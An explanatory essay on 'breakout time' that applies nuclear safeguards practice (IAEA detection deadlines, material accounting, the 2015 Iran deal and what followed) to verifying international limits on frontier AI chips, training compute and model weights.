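# Breakout time as a verification concept for frontier AI capabilities

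## What is breakout time, and why apply it to AI?

Breakout time is the time an actor needs, once it decides to try, to get from what an agreement permits to a defined forbidden result. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, where the actor is a state and the forbidden result is usually the material for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general for safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave the common definition in a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, as the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The IAEA calls that amount a significant quantity and puts it at about 27 kilograms of uranium.

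Researchers have looked to nuclear inspection for lessons about AI for some years; *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is an early detailed study. Breakout time, a narrower idea borrowed from the same field, shifts the focus from whether inspectors can detect cheating to whether they can detect it soon enough.

### Detection, response and breakout

An agreement gains protection from verification only if others can find a violation and answer it before it succeeds. Call the detection delay D: the time between the start of a violation and the moment others have a credible finding of it. Call the response time L: the time between that finding and a response that takes effect. With B for breakout time, the condition is

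D + L < B.

Suppose breakout time, B, is 12 months, inspectors need 5 months to reach a credible finding, and governments need another 4 to make a response work. The response takes effect in month 9, with 3 months to spare. Now suppose better equipment cuts B to 8 months. Inspectors and governments work as fast as before, so the response still takes effect in month 9, a month after the violation has succeeded. To repair the agreement, the parties would have to detect cheating in under 4 months, respond in under 3, or lower what the agreement permits until B exceeds 9 months again.

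Heinonen similarly reasoned that Iran's breakout time had to cover detection time plus "action time", the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. He warned that administrative delays and disputes could use up several months of breakout time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a related IAEA rule of thumb that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into bomb components.

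The economist Li Gan applies the condition to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two rival countries that have both paused AI development, one of them ahead. If the trailing country secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the advance and restart its own programme (or reach the scheduled end of the pause) before the other catches up. In this model, the response is to start racing again, and the forbidden result is overtaking the leader, regardless of what the AI can do. A different forbidden result, such as an AI system that can design a biological weapon, would give a different B for the same country with the same chips.

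D and B must both start at the first act that breaks the agreement. Before then, an actor can lawfully recruit staff, write software and collect data, which shortens the remaining work and gives inspectors nothing to find. A prudent estimate of B should therefore assume a cheat who has prepared well.

### Declared and covert breakout

D depends heavily on where the cheating happens and how hard the state tries to hide it. In a breakout from declared sites, a state uses facilities that inspectors already know. Heinonen estimated that if Iran had not tried to conceal such a breakout, the IAEA would have noticed within two weeks at worst, and its board would have needed another week or two to take formal action. With concealment, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, whose results take at least two months, and a second round of sampling and Iranian explanations would add at least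 another month. That would leave other governments three or four months to act, which he called "an extremely short time".

Covert breakout, or sneakout, uses hidden facilities. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) rated secret stocks and secret production as the largest challenge for monitoring. It set aside open diversion from declared sites because this would give timely warning. Hidden material gives very little warning. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and their radiation is easy to shield and hard to detect beyond about 100 metres. The council concluded that the surest way to find such a store is to be told about it by someone who knows.

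A hidden programme is often smaller and slower than a declared one, so its breakout time (B) is longer, but its detection time (D) can be longer still. For example, a secret plant might need 36 months where a declared one would need 12. If a response takes 4 months, the secret plant succeeds unless someone finds it before month 32.

A state can also combine the two by enriching uranium partway at a known plant and finishing at a small undeclared one, as Heinonen described. He also described "creep-out", in which a state slowly exceeds a limit without any single dramatic breach. Under the interim deal of November 2013, Iran was supposed to hold less than 7.5 tons of low-enriched uranium in gas form, but no IAEA report had shown the stock below that level by the time he wrote.

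### Why a safe-looking limit can be too high

A limit set at a level that is harmless in itself can still allow a stock that shortens breakout time. Uranium enriched to 3.5 percent is far below the about 90 percent that a weapon needs. But according to the Washington Institute figures, Iran's roughly 9,000 working centrifuges would have needed six to seven months to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium, and only three months from the 3.5 percent uranium that Iran already held. An inspection system with D + L of five months would have been fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second.

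This problem may be worse for AI, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Gan uses a scale of capability that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In his scenario, going from the bottom to the top at full speed takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. A limit at the halfway mark would look cautious but would leave a breakout time of three months. These numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. The model assumes that research with a given amount of computing power goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With a smaller factor the change would be less abrupt, but progress would still speed up toward the top, so distance from danger on a capability scale is a poor guide to the time left.

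The alternative is to estimate D + L, decide how much margin is needed, and set the limit low enough that B exceeds D + L by at least that margin. The 2015 Iran deal took this approach with its one-year target, and a September 2026 proposal would do the same for an AI pause.

### Chips, training and weights

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, which they link by the thousand into clusters and house in data centres. In AI, "compute" means the computing power these chips provide.

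Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total depends on how many chips run, how fast and for how long. Ignoring the losses that come with larger clusters, 10,000 chips running for 100 days do the same arithmetic as 100,000 chips running for 10. Estimating breakout time from a ceiling on FLOP therefore also requires knowing how many chips the actor could use.

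Many proposals still use such ceilings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that restricting dangerous development directly would be better, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case for each system, but that AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that, so a compute threshold has to be used instead.

Inference, which means running a trained model to serve users or do work, uses the same chips as training. In Gan's scenario, a leading laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers. An agreement that stopped the research but let the laboratory keep serving customers would leave many chips running lawfully, and a breakout from declared sites could begin by switching those chips to training.

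A model's weights are the file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with this file and suitable chips and software can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example to make a general model better at law or programming, and it usually takes far less compute than the original training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so anyone with a copy can run and fine-tune it without asking the developer.

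The distinction between declared and covert breakout also applies to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats checks on declared compute and the search for undeclared compute as separate goals. It argues that a set of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will choose the route where discovery is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in declared data centres and 30 percent in hidden ones, their overall chance of catching such a cheat is close to 30 percent. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it would be difficult to hide a facility with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but inspectors could not fully rule out that one had been deliberately concealed.

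### Why the question is live in late 2026

Until recently, most of this was a matter for specialists. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, reproduced in the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* post, did not call for a slowdown now. In it, they conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

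In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, went further and argued for slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training. The first step was to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second was coordination among companies in democracies, and the third was an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Embedded evaluators could make D very short in a company that admits them, but they would not help detect undeclared projects, which is the harder part of the third step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, while still rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

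Others do want a pause or a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify the caps. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two countries move nearly all chips into data centres that each side can audit, and later pause together. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to the plan, gives the project's estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second figure is an estimate of B for covert breakout, and if it is right, inspectors could take years to find the project and still be in time. The essay also concedes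 that better chips and algorithms will steadily reduce the hardware a dangerous project needs.

It is uncertain whether governments will agree to anything of this kind. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, noted that Beijing had dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering", though Singer thought Beijing might change its position as Chinese companies saw serious risks in their own models. He also described the science of verification as nascent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort. Chinese and Western researchers are at least working on the problem together. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out ways to turn shared safety goals into claims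 that each side could check.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence requires a way to detect violations in time to respond. If breakout takes eight months, inspectors who find every violation but take ten months to do so offer no protection. A pause therefore needs some estimate of how fast a cheating party could move. So does a pacing agreement, because a party that secretly exceeds the agreed speed can build up a lead before anyone objects.

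Such an account needs something to measure. Inspectors could count chips and work out how long a forbidden training run would take on them. They could track who holds the weights of the most capable models, or estimate how far fine-tuning could carry a permitted model towards a forbidden capability. All of these measures are doubtful for two reasons. Weights can be copied without removing the original, so the owner's inventory would look the same after a theft. Chips and training methods are also improving quickly, so an estimate of B that was sound when the parties signed could be badly wrong a year later.

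## How do nuclear inspectors turn breakout time into detection deadlines?

The IAEA starts with an amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb and estimates how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. It then times its inspections to detect diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use, within roughly that period.

### From an amount of material to a deadline

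The starting amount is the significant quantity. IAEA (2022), the current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium containing that much uranium-235 weighs 27 or 28 kilograms in total. For low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in processing and machining, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction.

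Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal components of a bomb. Plutonium metal needs little more than shaping. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so a state would first have to separate it behind heavy shielding. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

The IAEA set out three timeliness detection goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary, following its rule of thumb that detection time should roughly match conversion time.

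| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or in unused fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated (spent) fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals can give a state enough time to make bomb components before inspectors notice that material is missing. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could have bomb components in ten days, with the next inspection still almost three weeks away. Even for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. Detection alone can therefore take as long as conversion or longer, which leaves no time for a response and fails the condition D + L < B.

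Conversion time understates how long a state would need to make a weapon, because it leaves out transporting the material and assembling the device. It also assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed with dummy materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. A state that still had some of this to do would take longer. The agency also counts on deterrence, since a state that expects to be caught within weeks may not try at all, though the agency concedes that nobody can really quantify this effect.

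### How sure do inspectors need to be?

A monthly visit gives a detection delay of a month only if the inspectors would notice the loss when they came. They rarely measure everything. They take a random sample, whose size depends on the chance of detection they want. For a store of N similar containers, the IAEA's basic formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

rounded up, where n is the number of containers to check, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors will tolerate, and d is the smallest number of containers a cheat would have to empty to get a significant quantity.

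Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A cheat who needs 8 kilograms must empty four cans, so d is 4. Inspectors must check 88 cans for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, but only 11 for a 20 percent chance. In 2001 the IAEA was using 90 percent and 20 percent as its "high" and "low" detection probabilities.

The detection probability also affects the deadline. If each monthly visit has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the loss, the cumulative chance takes 11 visits, or almost a year, to reach 90 percent. If each visit has a 90 percent chance, one is enough. An agreement that requires monthly inspections without specifying a detection probability therefore does not set a one-month detection deadline.

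The cheat might also take 200 grams from each of 40 cans, which yields the same 8 kilograms. Because so many cans are now short, a sample of 12 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one. But the inspectors must notice that a can is 10 percent light, which requires a more precise instrument than distinguishing a full can from an empty one. The agency therefore divides its sample among several measuring methods, some quick and rough, others slow and exact.

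### Balancing the books

Cans can be counted. In a plant that processes powders, liquids or gases, inspectors need a different check, material balance accounting, which resembles a bank reconciliation. For each area of a plant and each period, usually about a year, they calculate

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the stock measured at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. If a plant starts with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790, it should have 50 left. If the operator measures only 44, MUF is 6 kilograms.

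A gap of 6 kilograms does not prove a theft, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes. When a plant closes its material balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for separating plutonium from spent fuel. One percent of 800 kilograms of plutonium is 8 kilograms, which is a significant quantity, so a gap of 6 is within one standard deviation.

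Inspectors raise an alarm only when material unaccounted for (MUF) is too large to be a likely measurement error, often at two or three standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 8 kilograms and the threshold is two, or 16 kilograms, a cheat who took 8 kilograms during the year would set off the alarm only about 16 percent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more cheats but also cause more false alarms. In a commercial plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

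More frequent material balances make a sudden theft, which the agency calls abrupt diversion, easier to detect. If the 800-kilogram plant did a balance every month, and if the error shrank in proportion, the monthly uncertainty would be about 0.7 kilograms and a loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious. Someone could still take 0.7 kilograms a month, within the uncertainty each time, and have enough for a bomb by the end of the year. The agency calls this protracted diversion and looks for it in the trend of MUF over several periods. It also backs up the accounts with seals and cameras.

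The method works because plutonium and uranium are conserved. Material taken from one place is missing there and must be somewhere else, except for changes through nuclear reactions and decay, which physicists can calculate. Sampling relies on the same fact, since an emptied can stays empty until someone refills it. Inspectors must also be able to measure the material precisely enough to distinguish a bomb's worth from measurement error, which is hard at large plutonium plants even though plutonium is conserved. Anything that an AI agreement counted would need both properties, or inspectors would need a method that doesn't depend on them.

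The IAEA lists several ways a state could cheat on its nuclear material accounts, including falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting several plants at the same time. When they find something odd, they normally begin by asking the state for an explanation, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes. They may then repeat measurements, sometimes with a process line shut down for a recount, or request a special inspection with wider access. These steps come between the first sign of trouble and a credible finding, so they add to the detection delay.

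### Listing the routes to a bomb

Fixed deadlines for each material did not suit states with different nuclear industries, and they did not help inspectors find material that a state had never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside the sites they were visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and later with plans tailored to each state.

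Those plans rest on acquisition path analysis. Analysts list every technically plausible sequence of steps by which the state could get one significant quantity in metal form, regardless of whether it wants to. In one of the IAEA's examples, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared location.

Inspectors have a chance of detection at each step, but later detection leaves less time. If reprocessing takes four months and metalworking takes one, noticing the missing fuel at once leaves five months, while finding the metal workshop leaves less than one. The 2022 glossary similarly defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a path. It no longer has an entry for timeliness detection goals, but it keeps conversion times and a timeliness requirement for inspections.

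A hypothetical state with a stock of low-enriched uranium and a research reactor might be able to enrich the uranium at a hidden plant in 8 months, make plutonium covertly in the reactor in 18 months, or do everything in secret, from mining onwards, in 36 months. (These times are invented.) Inspectors might check the uranium every few months and the reactor less often, and rely on environmental samples and outside intelligence to detect the entirely secret route. For each objective, the agency can set a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. It can reduce its inspection effort at some sites once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, a conclusion it draws only for states with an Additional Protocol in force.

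### Iran: a limit built from a breakout time

The IAEA sets its deadlines by taking a state's nuclear industry as given and working out how often to inspect it. The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) also changed Iran's nuclear industry. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and wanted it to be at least a year.

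Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them enriching. The deal cut the total to about 6,100, all of them an old model called the IR-1, and allowed 5,060 of those to enrich uranium. It also cut the stock of low-enriched uranium by about 98 percent, to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use) enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

A rough calculation shows why those numbers give about a year. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

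S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)),

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. To make 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, leaving 0.4 percent in the waste, S is about 4,700 units. An IR-1 delivers around 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need a little over 12 months. With the permitted stock as a head start, the time falls to between 10 and 11 months, and the delays of rearranging and restarting the machines would push it up again. The stock alone could not have made a bomb, as it contained only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

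The deal also shortened detection time. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own secret supply of uranium and centrifuges.

### What happened after 2018

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. It passed the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit in July 2019, then enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April.

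Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, so little remains once uranium reaches 60 percent. Turning about 49 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into a bomb's worth at 90 percent takes about 62 separative work units, roughly one percent of the effort needed from natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges that the deal allowed could do that work in about five days. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

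Other governments knew about these steps because Iran announced many of them itself and inspectors reported them within weeks. Breakout time collapsed even though inspectors detected the declared breaches, because it had depended on limits that Iran stopped observing after the United States withdrew from the deal. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed the deal's cameras in June 2022, so inspectors lost track of how many new centrifuges it was making.

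On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the significant-quantity measure. In late September, UN sanctions returned under a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal that required no new Security Council vote. This clause is a possible model for automatic responses elsewhere.

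Inspectors can lose track of a site they have been told about. On 12 June that year, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

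A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By June the agency had no information on the enriched uranium and considered itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). A preliminary deal between the United States and Iran that month raised hopes of access. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wanted "very strong" verification of Iran's pledge not to build a bomb (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). He expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran would allow this only after a final agreement (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

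The inspectors were still waiting in November. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

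Nobody outside Iran can now give a reliable breakout time. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, and Grossi has seen no sign of attempts to rebuild the damaged sites, according to Sky News Arabia's Arabic-language report *غروسي*. That suggests a longer B. But he acknowledged in August that Iran keeps "many capabilities" (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains ‘many capabilities’*). Experts cited in ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have the uranium for up to ten bombs. By the same rough calculation as before, about 830 of the old IR-1 machines could enrich one bomb's worth from that stock in a month, as could far fewer of the newer models. A plant that small would be much easier to hide than the one the deal allowed.

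The bombing probably lengthened breakout time by destroying centrifuges. But it also lengthened the detection delay, perhaps by more, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since.

### Is breakout time the right thing to measure?

A common complaint among nuclear specialists is that breakout time covers only the production of enough material for a weapon. A state must still make the metal core, build the explosives around it and, to threaten a distant target, fit the device to a missile. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the material in under two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon. North Korea took longer. It expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, said in 2003 that it had finished reprocessing its stored fuel rods, and first tested a bomb in October 2006.

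Defenders reply that producing the material is the last step that outsiders can reliably watch. Enrichment plants are large and inspectors know many of them, whereas a team designing a bomb can work in ordinary buildings. Once enough metal for a bomb has left a declared site, it could be almost anywhere. On this view, a prudent government should not count on the extra months that weapon-building takes. That seems right for setting limits, but it is less persuasive when a government has to decide how urgently to act, since ignoring those months could push it into a strike that it had time to avoid.

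Covert sites are a harder problem because published breakout estimates normally cover only known plants, and Iraq's secret programme shows that the danger is real. Supporters of the 2015 Iran deal pointed to its monitoring of uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, which made a secret plant harder to supply. They also argued that tight limits on declared sites would at least force a cheat onto a slower route. But the first safeguard works only while the monitoring continues. After inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, breakout estimates for the declared plants covered less and less of what Iran might be able to do.

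Critics also object to the worst-case assumptions behind breakout estimates, which tend to assume that centrifuges run smoothly, that engineers can rearrange them without problems, and that a government would risk war for a single untested bomb. Real programmes are often much slower. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that many weapons projects since 1970 dragged on or failed because their governments managed the scientists badly. Other critics think the estimates are too long, because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less than a significant quantity.

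The worst case has some historical support, because at least one government has been willing to gamble on a single weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make one bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, hoping to finish before inspectors could stop it. The project was behind schedule when the Gulf War bombing started, and the war ended it before it got far.

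Iran offers evidence on the other side, because its very short breakout time was a poor guide to what it would do next. From 2021 to mid-2025 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in weeks or less, but nobody has shown that it did. It may have wanted the ability to build a bomb more than the bomb itself, a strategy known as hedging. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a more recent shift from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Tehran has since raised the prospect of 90 percent enrichment, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Defenders of breakout time would answer that it was meant to tell other governments how little time they would have if Iran's intentions changed, not to predict those intentions, and nobody has shown that the estimates of that time were badly wrong.

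## What would count as breakout in AI?

Physics largely determines the end point of a nuclear breakout, which the IAEA quantifies as one "significant quantity" of nuclear material. AI has no agreed equivalent, so negotiators would have to choose what to forbid before anyone could estimate how long a party would take to achieve it. They would also have to agree on the starting point, which is the chips, models and methods that each party may lawfully keep.

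### Four possible end points

| End point | What could be measured | Who would judge | Threshold or continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a compute limit | Chips, running time, FLOP | Inspectors with access to data centres | Sharp threshold, placed by negotiators |
| A tested dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon | Test results for a finished model | Evaluators with specialist knowledge | Continuum of scores with a chosen cut-off |
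| AI that automates AI research | The share of research AI does, and the resulting speed-up | Evaluators inside the developer | Continuum |
| A decisive lead over a rival | The gap between the two sides' best models | Each government for itself | Continuum, perhaps with a threshold at superintelligence |

A compute limit is the easiest kind of limit to police, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, and inspectors can notice it before the model is finished. But compute is only a proxy for what the model can do. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls it a warning indicator and points out that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds that even a cap below today's usual training runs would not pause development, because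 training data and algorithms would keep improving.

A dangerous capability is closer to what people fear, but evaluators can confirm it only once there is a model to test, and by then the violation has succeeded. Evaluators may also lack the skill to confirm it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector must be as capable as the inspected party to verify capabilities, but not to verify physical material. That seems too strong for some tests, since anyone can see whether a model has broken into a test network. It is more convincing for biology, where evaluators cannot safely carry out the model's plan to find out whether it works.

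Automated AI research is hard to define as an end point because a company where AI does 90 percent of the research differs only in degree from one where it does half. Mostly insiders would be able to tell the difference. But this end point affects all the others, since AI that speeds up research would also speed up the search for algorithms that need less compute. A limit on training compute would then become ineffective, and inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

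Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the rival has. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows whether seven months is decisive. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that AI has a decisive threshold. They argue that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

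The choice makes a large difference to breakout time. Imagine a cheat who passes a compute limit in month 2, has a model that can help with a biological weapon in month 6, and automates AI research in month 15. If detection and response together take 9 months, other governments would be in time to prevent only the last. (The dates are invented.)

An agreement could use two of these end points together. Inspectors would raise the alarm at the compute limit, but breakout time would be measured to the dangerous capability, so there would be some time to respond after the limit was crossed. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, because a state with enough material for a bomb still has to build one.

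### A limit set by the time left

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, applies the logic of the 2015 Iran deal to an AI pause. Its author would base the limit on how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The author considers this better than three more familiar limits: a freeze at the current frontier, a ban on dangerous capabilities alone, and a cap on chips or training compute. Under the proposal, even a harmless model could be forbidden if such a team could quickly turn it into a gravely dangerous one.

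The proposal counts AI as gravely dangerous if it could take control from humans or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. Its target is narrower, covering only AI that improves itself without human help or AI that can help people carry out a biological attack.

The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author thinks governments and other institutions need about a year to react, but concedes this figure is somewhat arbitrary. The rest is a margin for error, because AI progress is hard to predict. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

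Both of those examples assume that an estimate of breakout time could be three times too long. A two-year target could then mean only eight months, less than the year the proposal is meant to guarantee. Only a three-year target, the top of the proposed range, would still leave at least a year.

Even a two-year breakout time would be hard to achieve. The author thinks that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing today's models would probably leave too little time. An agreement could lengthen breakout time by reducing the number of chips or by destroying the weights of the most capable models. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Destroying them would also slow competitors who rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

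The two measures can substitute for each other. In the author's illustration, an agreement that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed twice as many chips but no model better than the older Fable 5.0.

Judging by the author's figures, destroying weights would probably not add enough time to reach three years. The author estimates that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Nobody can recall open-weight models, so no agreement could set a limit below what they can already do. Destroying every closed model above that level would therefore add at most six to eight months to the one or two years that remain, for a total of 18 to 32 months. The gain would probably be smaller, because the engineers who built GPT-6 would still know how to rebuild it. To reach three years, an agreement would also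 have to remove many chips.

The proposal also lets the authority in charge tighten the limit later. Suppose the agreement permits models up to a hypothetical Model 8, and someone then leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The authority could order the destruction of Model 8 and lower the limit to Model 7. If a rogue developer published the weights of a forbidden model, the authority could cut the number of chips that everyone else may hold. These changes would keep the limit current. But a company could lose its best model because of something someone else did, which gives it a strong reason to fight the change or hide a copy.

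The proposal's contrast between AI progress, which speeds up as it goes, and uranium enrichment, where every additional pound takes the same work, is misleading. Additional pounds do take the same work at a fixed level of enrichment, but raising the level gets easier as it goes, as Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium showed. The more important difference is that engineers can calculate how the work changes as enrichment rises, while nobody knows how the pace of AI progress will change as AI improves. If research problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them, the last stretch could even be the slowest. The proposed limit would then be stricter than necessary, which would be expensive but not dangerous.

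Inspectors cannot directly measure a two-year breakout time. The negotiators of the Iran deal turned their one-year goal into caps on centrifuges and uranium, and AI negotiators would similarly have to set caps on chips, training and models. The proposal is best understood as a rule for choosing those caps.

### Limits fixed in advance

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sets four numerical limits.

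| Limit | What it does | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs | Slightly below the leading models of August 2025 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs of further training on models that predate the treaty | People already have these models, but large modifications can still be stopped |
| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring above this level | Hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |
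| 16 H100 chips, or equivalent | Requires larger clusters to be in declared, monitored facilities | Cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the treaty would allow. Scher and his colleagues expected models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

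They chose the chip limit to fit the compute limits. By their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheater with a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily cross the monitoring threshold, but a prohibited training run would be impractically slow.

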